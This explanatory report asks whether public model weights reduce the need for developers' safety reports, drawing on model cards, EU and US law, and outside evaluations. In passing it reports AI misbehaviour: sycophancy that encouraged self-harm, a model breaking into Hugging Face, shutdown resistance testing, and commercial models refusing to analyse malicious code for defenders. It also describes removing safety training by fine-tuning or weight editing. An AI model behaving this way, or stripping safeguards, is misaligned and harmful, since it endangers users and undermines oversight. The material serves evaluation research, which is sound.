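# Do Public Model Weights Reduce the Need for Developers' Safety Reports?

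## What is a safety report, and what does publishing weights add?

A safety report is an AI developer's published account of a model's risks, the tests the developer ran and the safeguards it put in place. It may be called a "system card" or "model card", or be part of a longer technical report. Some developers also publish the model's weights, as files that anyone can download, run and alter. Outsiders can then test the model without asking permission, so some people conclude that the developer's report matters less. Whether they are right depends on how much of the report's contents someone could work out from the files alone.

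### Weights, hosted access and fully open releases

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which training adjusts little by little until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, similarly defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.

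Published weights are a small download compared with the work of training them. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of these two open-weight models has about 117 billion weights and took 2.1 million hours of chip time to train. The finished model takes up roughly 65 gigabytes and runs on a single data-center chip. The smaller model needs only 16 gigabytes of memory.

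Most people use AI through hosted access, where the model stays on a company's servers and users send it requests through a website or a programming interface (an API). The company can then add safeguards to stop harmful use. Some safeguards are built into the weights, as when training teaches a model to refuse certain requests. Others run alongside the model, such as filters that scan questions and answers.

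An open-weight release weakens both kinds of safeguard. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can switch off any filters that come with the model. They can also remove its trained-in refusals by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new examples. People have already done this to thousands of open text models. Fine-tuning can also add abilities. A developer can't take a release back, either. When outside evaluators found in 2025 that an update to GPT-4o had made the hosted model flatter users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It can't do that for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

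Developers have begun to write this difference into their rules. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes a policy under which the Chinese company DeepSeek assesses its downloadable models separately from its website and API. The policy requires DeepSeek to test candidates for open release with the service-level safeguards off, because others could run them that way.

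A developer can publish a model's weights without publishing its training data or code. A fully open release includes all three, so that others can study how the developer made the model and try to repeat it. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Methodology* scores the availability of a model's weights separately from disclosure of its data and methods. When it launched the index, Artificial Analysis (2025) found such disclosure "much rarer" than open weights. The OLMo models from the research institute Ai2, which come with data and code, had the top score of 89. The firm cited gpt-oss as a prominent example of a model with open weights but minimal other disclosure.

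Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published in January 2026, is a more typical release. The European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) entry lists the final model's weights, a permissive license, a preprint, a model card and a description of the hardware. The index's reviewers found no training code and no weights for the base model, the earlier version that a developer trains further to produce the one people use. The fields for training data, a datasheet (a standard description of a dataset) and a peer-reviewed paper are blank. Moonshot had released more a few months earlier with *Kimi K2*, whose entry in the index links to base weights and to code for part of the training process.

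Even a complete entry in this index would not be a safety report. Its model-card category covers architecture, training, fine-tuning and evaluation in general, but no category covers whether the developer tested for dangerous abilities or what it did about them.

### What a full safety report contains

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI, lists in detail what a safety report should contain. Signatories commit to writing a "Model Report" for each model and giving it to the EU's AI Office, but they need not publish it. California's SB 53 requires less detail but makes publication mandatory. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must post summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law applies to models above a very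 high threshold of training compute. It counts making a model available for "modification" or "copying" as deployment, so publishing weights also triggers the duty.

Between them, the EU list and the gpt-oss model card give a good picture of what a full report holds for an open-weight model.

A safety report starts with training data and methods. OpenAI reports that it trained gpt-oss on trillions of tokens (word fragments) of text and used filters it had built for GPT-4o to remove harmful material, particularly about hazardous biology. A companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), adds that the company cut several biology datasets by about half. A tester can measure what the model knows about biology, but the weights do not directly show what the developer removed. Casper and colleagues (2026) complain that model cards also tend to omit how much data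 the developer filtered, which makes it hard to work out why filtering succeeds in one model and fails in another.

Safety reports also cover tests for dangerous capabilities, whose results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort a tester puts into drawing out the most a model can do. To simulate an attacker, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model to comply with unsafe requests, then trained one version on expert biology data and another on hacking exercises. Its internal safety group concluded that neither version reached the company's "High" risk threshold. In one test, the models had to fix serious errors in 108 laboratory protocols, and every model scored below 42%, the median for scientists with PhDs. Such a score would mean little without the method and the human baseline, and the EU code requires both. The code also asks for at least five random samples of inputs and outputs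 from each relevant test.

A safety report should describe what the safeguards are meant to do and where they stop. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse illicit requests and to prioritize the instructions of the business running it over the user's. It calls its report a "model card" rather than a "system card" because many different parties will build the models into their own systems, and it warns that some businesses will have to add protections to match those in OpenAI's products. OpenAI also chose not to train the model's written reasoning to look acceptable, because such training can teach a model to hide misbehavior. As a result, the reasoning may contain language that breaks OpenAI's own policies. Without this explanation, an outsider who found such language could easily mistake it for an oversight.

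Known failures are the easiest part of a safety report for outsiders to check. gpt-oss-120b resisted attempts to extract its hidden instructions 83% of the time, compared with 99% for OpenAI's hosted o4-mini. On a set of short factual questions, it gave wrong answers 78% of the time, compared with 75% for o4-mini. Anyone with the weights and similar questions could run tests like these.

Finally, a safety report gives the reasoning behind the release. Under the EU code, the report should explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable, under what foreseeable conditions that justification would fail, and how the company reached its decision. OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss by arguing that a capable attacker could not fine-tune the model to the "High" threshold and that other open models were already about as capable in biology. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights*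 (2026) makes a similar comparison for the company's Inkling models and concludes that their release was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. Such arguments are open to dispute, and a good report gives readers the information they need to challenge them. For example, OpenAI discloses that outside experts made 22 recommendations about its fine-tuning tests, that it acted on 11, and that it turned down three that reviewers had marked as highly urgent.

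### Three levels of access

How much of this an outsider could supply depends on their access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts outside testing by what the tester gets to see. With black-box access, testers send the model inputs and study its outputs. With white-box access, they can also read the weights, watch the activity inside the network as it processes a request, and fine-tune the model. Grey-box access, a partial view of the internals, falls between these two. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the model, including documents, code, training data and internal test results. The table adapts the paper's comparison.

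| What a tester can do | Black-box: query the model | White-box: inspect and alter it | Outside-the-box: see documents, data and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run test questions and handwritten attacks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Compute attacks from the model's internals | No | Yes | No |
| Study how the model represents ideas | No | Yes | No |
| Fine-tune the model | No | Yes | No |
| Evaluate the developer's methods | No | No | Yes |
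| Examine the training data | No | No | Yes |
| Design tests that complement the developer's own | No | No | Yes |

Publishing weights gives everyone the first two columns, which is a substantial gain. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system. When Casper and colleagues surveyed the field in January 2024, publicly known outside audits of leading proprietary models had rarely gone beyond that minimum.

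White-box access can also help answer questions that queries leave open. For example, a tester can query a model to look for signs that it panders to users' politics. With the weights, the tester can check whether the model's internal activity distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones. If it doesn't, that is much stronger evidence that the model treats them alike than a failure to find pandering through queries. Fine-tuning can bring out harmful abilities that don't appear in ordinary use.

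The third column stays empty unless the developer fills it. Casper and colleagues give several reasons why this outside-the-box information matters. An auditor who knows that the people who rated a model's answers during training were an unrepresentative group can look for biases they may have passed on. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found child-abuse material that earlier checks had missed. A developer's internal test results let auditors focus on whatever the developer did not test. A safety report is also outside-the-box information, but often only a small part of it. Casper and colleagues rank a high-level model card well below comprehensive records of training and testing.

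The French company Mistral released the weights of its Mistral 3 models without the training data. Anyone can download the models and measure how they perform, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether the training data included the test questions. If it did, a high score may reflect memorization more than skill. Liesenfeld (2025), writing for the European index, called true performance evaluation "impossible", which overstates the problem.

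Outsiders have white-box access only to the versions a developer publishes. Casper and colleagues note that auditors can better judge an attempted fix if they have the weights from before and after it. For Kimi K2.5, outsiders have the final model but no base model to compare it with.

### Four uses of a safety report

The best-known use of a safety report is to tell the public what a model can do. In SB 53's opening findings, California's legislators wrote that more information about frontier models' capabilities would benefit public trust in AI. It matters little for this purpose who runs the tests, as long as they run them well.

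A report also informs the decision to release the model. Signatories of the EU code commit to going ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable, and to writing the Model Report before the model reaches the market. DeepSeek's policy, as TechNode describes it, forbids publishing the weights of models in its highest capability tier without documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin. This work has to happen while the weights are still private. Outsiders can contribute at that stage only if the developer allows it, as Thinking Machines Lab did when it gave four organizations early access to Inkling.

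The third use is to hold the developer to its commitments. Many developers have published frameworks in which they set out which risks they will test for and what they will do about them. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes the Model Report as the document in which a company shows how it applied its framework to a particular model. California prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. If a company publishes no account of its testing, regulators and the public have much less to check.

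Finally, a report can help outsiders test a model properly. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to work with a particular chat format and says that using it correctly is "critical" to getting the best out of the models. In a long conversation, for example, the software running the model should delete the model's reasoning from earlier turns. A tester who has the weights but misses that instruction may measure a weaker model than an attacker who read the documentation will use.

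## Who holds that public weights can replace safety documentation, and why?

The best-known defenses of open weights do not argue that developers may stop writing safety reports. Their authors make a broader claim, that AI becomes safer when many people can examine it. It takes several more steps to conclude that the developer's own account therefore matters less, and advocates usually leave those steps unstated. Written out, the argument has five premises:

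1. What matters in a safety report is a set of facts about the model, such as what it can do and how easily its safeguards fail.
2. Anyone who has the weights can establish those facts.
3. Competent people will do so, for the models and the risks that matter.
4. They will do it soon enough for the results to be useful.
5. Their results are reliable.

If all five hold, outsiders will supply everything a reader needs from the report. But each can fail on its own, as gpt-oss illustrates. Anyone with the weights can measure how well the model keeps its hidden instructions secret, but they can't learn from the weights which expert recommendations OpenAI rejected, because that is a fact about the company. The biology data that OpenAI filtered out is harder to classify, because removing it affected the model.

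The more a developer wants to leave out, the more the premises must support. A developer that publishes weights with no safety report needs the premises to hold for everything the report would have contained, not just for benchmark scores, as it would if it dropped only a table of those scores.

### What the advocates have said

Mozilla published its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* in 2023, as governments began discussing how to regulate advanced AI. More than 1,800 people signed it, including the security expert Bruce Schneier, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Yann LeCun, then at Meta. They conceded that people can abuse open models, but argued that the same is true of proprietary technology and that "increasing public access and scrutiny makes technology safer, not more dangerous." Mozilla Foundation applied this idea to the EU's draft AI Act, arguing that permissive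 licenses let researchers evaluate models' safety.

That covers the second and third premises, that outsiders can find a model's problems and that they will. But the signatories did not treat it as a reason for developers to disclose less. They asked for "openness, transparency, and broad access" together, and wanted regulators to adopt tools for monitoring large AI systems.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came closer to the full argument in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an essay published in July 2024 alongside the company's Llama 3.1 models. He argued that open models should cause less accidental harm because they are more transparent and many people can scrutinize them, and that open-source software had been more secure for the same reason. After describing Meta's own tests, he added that anyone could also test the models. On deliberate misuse, the journalism magazine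 CJR quoted his view that wide deployment lets "larger actors" check "smaller bad actors." Meta still released Llama 3.1 with a long technical paper that included a section on safety, so it did not offer the weights in place of a report.

A year later, in July 2025, Zuckerberg sounded less sure, writing that the risks of more advanced AI meant Meta would need to be careful about which models it opened (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*). Meta also set up a new research group and began to favor proprietary models it could charge for, according to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg's 6500-word vision*.

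In August 2026, Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* that the company "continues to be strongly supportive of open source" and would resume releasing some open models. Axios reported in *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control* (2026) that Meta had released the weights of one model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to release those of a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks.

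Zuckerberg still supports open models, but his main reason for thinking them safe has changed. He repeats that open-source systems have proven more secure because more people can find their weaknesses. He spends most of the essay, though, arguing that safety comes from a "balance of power": if many people and institutions have superintelligent AI, they will keep one another in check. On that view, a safety report matters less because the wide spread of the technology protects people, and outside testing has little to do with it. The newsletter Platformer objected that this turns AI safety into a question of who holds power, when the more worrying question is whether anyone can control the systems.

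Two of the essay's proposals also suggest that Zuckerberg does not think public testing after release is enough. Meta's independent directors are to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them. He also wants leading developers to give the government intermediate versions of new models during training, so that it can fix weaknesses in critical systems early.

The broadest recent defense is an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 24, 2026). The copy on NVIDIA's website has 25 signatures, including those of Meta and Mozilla, and Mozilla evidently still holds its 2023 view. By early August the letter had 235 signatures, according to the software developer Simon Willison. In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Willison interprets the letter as an effort to prevent government limits on open-weight models. OpenAI signed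 late, and Anthropic did not sign.

The companies argue that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect," whereas open weights let a broad community examine a model's behavior, find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. They suggest that AI safety may depend on giving more people the ability to test models. They also concede that a developer loses control of its weights once it publishes them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

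The letter does not mention safety reports. Its purpose is to oppose bans, and a company could agree with all of it and still publish a detailed report on each model, as OpenAI did. The signatories also ask policymakers to expand researchers' access to computing power and to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks, so they evidently do not expect outside testing to happen without support.

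### Does the comparison with open-source software hold?

Zuckerberg and the letter's signatories both appeal to the record of open-source software, whose code anyone can read. The programmer Eric Raymond summed up the argument for open source in the late 1990s: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He meant that the more people can look at a program, the more likely one of them will see what is wrong and know how to fix it.

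Weights are much harder to inspect than source code. Programmers write code for other programmers to read as well as for machines to run, so a reviewer can follow the part that handles passwords and notice a missing check. A model's weights are billions of numbers that no one wrote, and no single number stands for a rule such as "refuse to write malware." Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, raised this objection to the second premise. According to CJR, he accepts that openness works well for operating systems and other software but thinks AI models are fundamentally different because people can't scrutinize them in the same way.

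Published weights resemble a compiled program, which a computer can run but people can barely read. The closest equivalent to source code would be the training data and training code, which most open-weight developers keep private. Even with both, a reader could see how the developer made the model but not everything the model had learned.

Still, Hinton's point does not defeat the comparison, because security researchers do more than read code. They also feed programs strange inputs to see what breaks, and anyone with the weights can do the same to a model. Such tests can show that a model does something dangerous, but they are much worse at showing that it never will, which is often what the reader of a safety report wants to know. Reading source code seldom gives that assurance either.

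Making code public also doesn't ensure that anyone reads it carefully. In March 2012, OpenSSL, a free program used to encrypt much of the web's traffic, gained a new "heartbeat" feature. One computer sends another a short message and states its length, and the second computer sends the message back to confirm that the connection still works. OpenSSL didn't check that the stated length matched the message. An attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and get back up to 64 kilobytes of data from the server's memory, which could include passwords or encryption keys. The flaw, now known as Heartbleed, was in the public code for two years before anyone reported it. OpenSSL had one full-time developer at the time.

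Heartbleed is therefore a reason to be cautious about the third and fourth premises. Anyone could have checked the code, and many companies had good reason to, but no one disclosed the flaw for two years.

Defenders of open source reasonably reply that public code at least lets outsiders find and repair flaws. Teams at Google and the Finnish security company Codenomicon discovered Heartbleed independently. The Codenomicon engineers found it while improving a testing tool, which suggests that outsiders can find serious flaws by running a system as well as by reading its code. OpenSSL released a fix the day the flaw became public. Anyone could inspect the fix, and people who could not update right away could rebuild the program without the heartbeat feature. With a closed product, customers would have had to wait for the vendor to fix the flaw and then trust its claim that the fix worked.

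The comparison with AI models is weakest on fixing flaws. Zuckerberg's 2026 essay attributes the security of open-source systems partly to how easily users can upgrade. Companies installed the OpenSSL fix because Heartbleed put their own systems at risk, and a hospital running an open-weight model would have a similar reason to upgrade. But if the flaw is that the model will help someone carry out an attack, attackers are the users least likely to want the safer version, and they can keep the copy they have.

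Open-source software isn't much of a precedent for dropping documentation, either. OpenSSL published a security advisory with the Heartbleed fix, listing the affected versions and telling users what to do. A skilled programmer could have worked most of that out from the code, but the project wrote it down because most of its users could not.

### Which premises the critics dispute

Critics of open weights mostly argue about whether and when developers should release them, and few discuss safety reports directly. Their objections are still relevant to particular premises of the argument that public weights can replace safety documentation.

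Avijit Ghosh, who leads technical AI policy research at Hugging Face, disputes the first premise, that the facts that matter are facts about the model. Hugging Face is the main platform for sharing open models and signed the 2026 letter. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall quotes Ghosh as saying that "safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model," including the permissions an AI agent receives and whether it runs in an isolated environment. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, likewise told Hall that much of the danger lies in the surrounding software that turns a chatbot into an agent. People who download the same weights can therefore build systems with very different risks.

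This also counts against developers' reports, because a developer that publishes weights can't know every system that others will build with them. Ghosh's objection is stronger where the developer also runs the model in its own products, because only the developer can describe the filters and permissions it uses there. Casper and colleagues dispute the first premise for a different reason, arguing that auditors also need to know how a developer trained and tested its model.

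Bengüsu Özcan, Alex Petropoulos and Max Reddel, of the Centre for Future Generations, doubt that anyone reliably supplies the missing information when a developer reports little. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, they point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations. Those companies may also have judged their releases safe, they write, but "we can only take their word for it." If the third premise held, people could rely on outside results instead. They accept at least part of the second premise, agreeing that open weights let independent researchers stress-test AI systems. But they challenge the fourth, warning that a model's dangers may become clear only after a major misuse.

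Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues mainly from timing. In a reply to the open letter, he opposes a ban and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good." But he wants all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to go through mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, partly because no one can withdraw published weights. Biology worries him most, because a capable enough model might help someone weaponize a virus quickly, while building defenses takes years. If that is right, even an excellent outside evaluation three months after release would come too late to contain the danger.

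Amodei also disputes the letter's optimism about what outsiders will do with the weights. He thinks it at least as likely that broad access will help attackers more than defenders, and that open weights will make safeguards harder to develop. One case from the summer of 2026 supports the letter. Hall reports that after an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate because commercial American models had refused to analyze some of the malicious code. The case is evidence that defenders sometimes need a model without restrictions, but it doesn't settle whether attackers gain more from one.

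Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with free ones, and NVIDIA sells the chips that run open models. But Amodei's point about timing does not depend on his motives. It rests on the fact that no one can recall the weights, which the letter's signatories concede.

None of these critics focuses much on the fifth premise, that outsiders' results are reliable. Doubts about it come mainly from people who run evaluations. They worry that testers may fail to elicit a model's full abilities, and that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

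### How the law treats open weights

The European Union has written a limited version of the argument into law. Article 53 of its AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models four main duties, and its second paragraph excuses developers of some open-source models from two of them. The table is based on the European Commission's text of *Article 53*.

| Duty of the developer | Open-source model without systemic risk | Open-source model with systemic risk |
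|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, for authorities that request it | Excused | Required |
| Give companies that build on the model information about its abilities and limits | Excused | Required |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Required | Required |
| Publish a summary of the content used for training | Required | Required |

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and how to use it, under a license that lets people use, modify and distribute the model. The European Commission's *Recital 103* excludes components offered for a price or monetized through paid support or other related services. (Recitals are the passages at the start of an EU law in which legislators explain their reasons.) Putting a model on an open repository doesn't count as monetizing it.

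*Recital 102*, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, gives the reasons for the exemption. Legislators expected open models to support research, innovation and economic growth. They also treated a model as highly transparent if its weights, architecture and usage information are public. This resembles the second premise, that the weights give outsiders what they need. But the legislators never claim that anyone will redo the tests whose results the developer no longer has to document, and the exemption applies whether or not anyone does. To qualify, the developer still has to document the model's architecture and use.

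*Recital 104* sets two limits on the argument. It says that an open release "does not necessarily reveal substantial information on the data set" or show how the developer complied with copyright law. Developers of open models must therefore still publish the training summary and keep a copyright policy. The law thus rejects the second premise for one part of the documentation. These requirements are mainly meant to protect copyright holders, but people who want to know what dangerous material a model learned from face the same lack of information.

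The other limit concerns models with systemic risk, meaning risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10^25 calculations. According to the recital, being transparent and open-source is not a sufficient reason to exempt these models from the Act's obligations. Legislators don't explain this further, but the effect is that openness can replace some paperwork only where they expect the harm from a mistake to be modest.

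The exemption and its limit for systemic risk are still in force. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus, but the Commission's text, consolidated as of July 27, 2026, keeps both.

The voluntary EU code described earlier takes the same approach. Signatories need not complete its standard documentation form for free, open-source models that pose no systemic risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), which contains the Model Report, applies only to developers of models with systemic risk, including developers that publish their weights.

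That chapter also requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test the model, in addition to testing it themselves. An encyclopedia entry on the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists two exceptions. A developer can skip outside evaluation if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply with the code, or if it cannot appoint a suitably qualified evaluator. The third premise is that qualified evaluators will come forward without anyone hiring them, but by including the second exception, the drafters accepted that even a company looking for such evaluators may not find them.

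For monitoring after release, the code also requires signatories to give outside evaluators free access to the model, which they can do by publishing the weights. This is a sensible role for open weights in a reporting system, since outsiders can test the model and the developer still has to run its own tests and write up the results.

The two main state laws in the United States make no allowance for open weights. California's SB 53 counts publishing weights as deployment, so the reporting duties are the same. The law distinguishes between released and unreleased weights only where it requires large developers to describe how they secure "unreleased" weights against theft, which still allows a developer to publish weights on purpose. Many makers of open models fall outside SB 53's main reporting duties, but only because their revenue is too low or their models took no more than 10^26 calculations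 to train.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has no exemption for open weights either. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also defined deployment to include making a model available for modification or copying. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

The federal government has been more lenient. In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the cybersecurity risks of advanced models before release. Three people familiar with the policy told Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, that the framework does not apply to open-weight models. Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the exemption is for models made by American companies. The exemption may also be temporary, since China's state news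 agency reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* ("White House AI review excludes American open-weight models," 2026) that open models could face review later if their capabilities jump.

None of these accounts gives outsiders' ability to do the testing as the reason for the exemption. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models do not yet match the most advanced American ones, and that the administration wants to avoid rules so heavy that the country would lose its lead over China. The framework covers government tests, so an exemption from it does not change what state law requires a developer to publish. The White House had not released the framework's text by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

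## What have outside testers found out about open-weight models?

Outsiders have tested how well open-weight models can hack, how easily their safeguards fail and whether the models resist shutdown. Some of the results contradict the developer's own account, and others cover risks the developer had published nothing about. This is good evidence for the second premise, that outsiders can establish the facts about a model. But testers got several of the best-known results through hosted access, so they could have got them without the weights.

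### What the weights add to hosted access

A downloaded model doesn't change, so a second team can repeat the first team's test on exactly the same model. A company can change or withdraw a hosted model at any time, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, so a tester who returns a month later may be testing something else. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts this stability among the benefits of open weights, which it says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) offer a base that providers "can't change or deprecate."

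Testers who run the model themselves also know more about what they are testing. The US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), did this with GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights, ran the model on its own cloud servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its setup. It did not use Z.ai's API, and it warns that tests through the API might give different results, especially on safeguards.

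Taiwan's National Institute of Cyber Security (NICS) tried 500 attack prompts on a downloaded DeepSeek model for its *DeepSeek AI 離線下載模型資安測試報告* ("Security Test Report on DeepSeek's Downloadable AI Model"). NICS judged the downloaded model riskier than the online version because it seemed to come without any added protection, a difference that testers would have missed if they had tested only the website.

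The weights also let a tester remove a model's refusals and measure what it can do, instead of trying to trick it into answering harmful questions. For a closed model, only the developer can arrange anything similar. When CAISI compared the abilities of GLM-5.2 and models from OpenAI and Anthropic, it used versions of the American models that ordinary customers can't get, with their outer filters switched off.

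Researchers with the weights can also study what happens inside the model. UK AISI says some of its Model Transparency team's work depends on this.

Testers also don't need the developer's permission to evaluate an open-weight model. This matters to CAISI because the White House's AI plan directs it to evaluate advanced Chinese models. DeepSeek had little reason to help with CAISI's first study of its models, which the US Commerce Secretary presented in CAISI's announcement as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI." People can usually test a hosted model without permission too, but the company receives every question they send and can close their account. Testers who run a model privately can keep their questions secret from the developer.

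### What a model can do without its safeguards

Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, built free software for testing a model before and after someone strips out its safeguards. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, call the difference between the two results the "safety gap." For each version of the model, they estimate how much dangerous help it can give by multiplying two numbers:

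effective dangerous capability = accuracy on dangerous subjects × share of harmful requests answered

The toolkit gets the first number from nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless in themselves, though they test knowledge that is useful for building weapons, so models rarely refuse them. The software also records whichever of the four letters the model gives the highest probability, so it gets an answer even from a model that would have refused in writing.

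For the second number, the toolkit sends the model 1,111 openly harmful requests, and another AI model judges whether the first one complied. A single test of whether a model answers dangerous questions correctly would be ideal, but Dombrowski and colleagues knew of none, and publishing one could itself be a security risk.

The toolkit removes safeguards either by fine-tuning a model or by editing its weights directly. To imitate an attacker, the researchers fine-tuned models on 51 harmful requests paired with helpful answers. They also fine-tuned some models on only harmless examples, to see whether an ordinary user might weaken the safeguards by accident. The second method needs no training. It identifies the internal activity associated with refusing and edits the weights to suppress it, which requires access to the model's internals.

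Dombrowski and colleagues tested five of Meta's Llama-3 models (1 billion to 405 billion weights) and five of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models (0.5 billion to 72 billion) with and without their safeguards. Most of the Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of requests about biological weapons when the safeguards were in place, and with up to 95% when they were removed. Accuracy on the biology questions hardly changed, so Meta's safety training had mostly taught the models to refuse these requests without removing the underlying knowledge.

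The gap grew with the size of the model in both families. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest, but refusals hid this improvement. For example, if a small and a large model with those accuracies each answer 5% of harmful requests, they score about 0.03 and 0.04 and look almost equally safe. If both answer 95% once their safeguards are removed, they score about 0.52 and 0.81. The real results were less regular, since the 70-billion-weight Llama model answered many more harmful requests than the others even with its safeguards on. But the example shows why Dombrowski and colleagues call it misleading to judge an open-weight model with its safeguards on.

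Removing the safeguards by fine-tuning typically lowered the Llama models' scores on ordinary trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though larger models' scores fell less. The method that needs no training did almost no damage.

The scores are only a rough measure of danger. A model that answers multiple-choice questions correctly may still write poor instructions, so the formula can overstate the risk. The largest Llama model was too big for the toolkit to alter on the researchers' eight data-center chips, so they fine-tuned a compressed copy separately. Neither family had safeguards designed to resist tampering, and such safeguards might have narrowed the gap.

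Even so, the developers had not supplied this information. Dombrowski and colleagues found only a brief safety evaluation in Alibaba's report on Qwen-2.5, apparently done with the safeguards intact. Meta said it had assessed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but gave neither methods nor results, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations for its R1 model. OpenAI's fine-tuning tests on gpt-oss are an exception. When developers publish less, outsiders with the weights can supply much of the missing information.

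### How capable are the models?

Outside testers can also check developers' claims about their models' abilities. According to DeepSeek's technical report, V4 Pro was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) ran V4 Pro on its own cloud servers and concluded that the model was closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

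The two accounts differ mainly in their choice of tests. V4 Pro scored 90% on a public set of graduate-level science questions, one point behind Opus 4.6. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. DeepSeek may have picked benchmarks that suited its model, or the model may have learned from public test questions during training. CAISI's results don't show which. But CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it could not have picked them to make V4 Pro look bad.

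To combine nine benchmarks into one score, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing called item response theory. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between them:

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has an even chance of solving the task. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were more than ten times V4 Pro's.

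CAISI had also tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025. CAISI (2025) judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Both models solved 40% of the hacking challenges in Cybench, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%. CAISI also found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English. A Chinese developer is unlikely to put such a result in its own report. But CAISI published no results on whether the model refuses harmful requests, so its evaluation can't replace that part of a safety report.

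UK AISI compared open and closed models only on hacking. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from those a technically minded beginner could solve to those that require ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it, and V4 Pro matched a model released five months before it.

UK AISI also tested the models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model almost seven months older. From both sets of tests, the institute concluded that the best open models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

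Outsiders can measure the gap between open and closed models better than a developer can, because measuring it requires running the same tests on many companies' models. The gap matters because it is roughly how long defenders have to prepare before anyone can download a model as capable as today's best closed models. But UK AISI warns that it can't predict how soon open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to draw out their full abilities.

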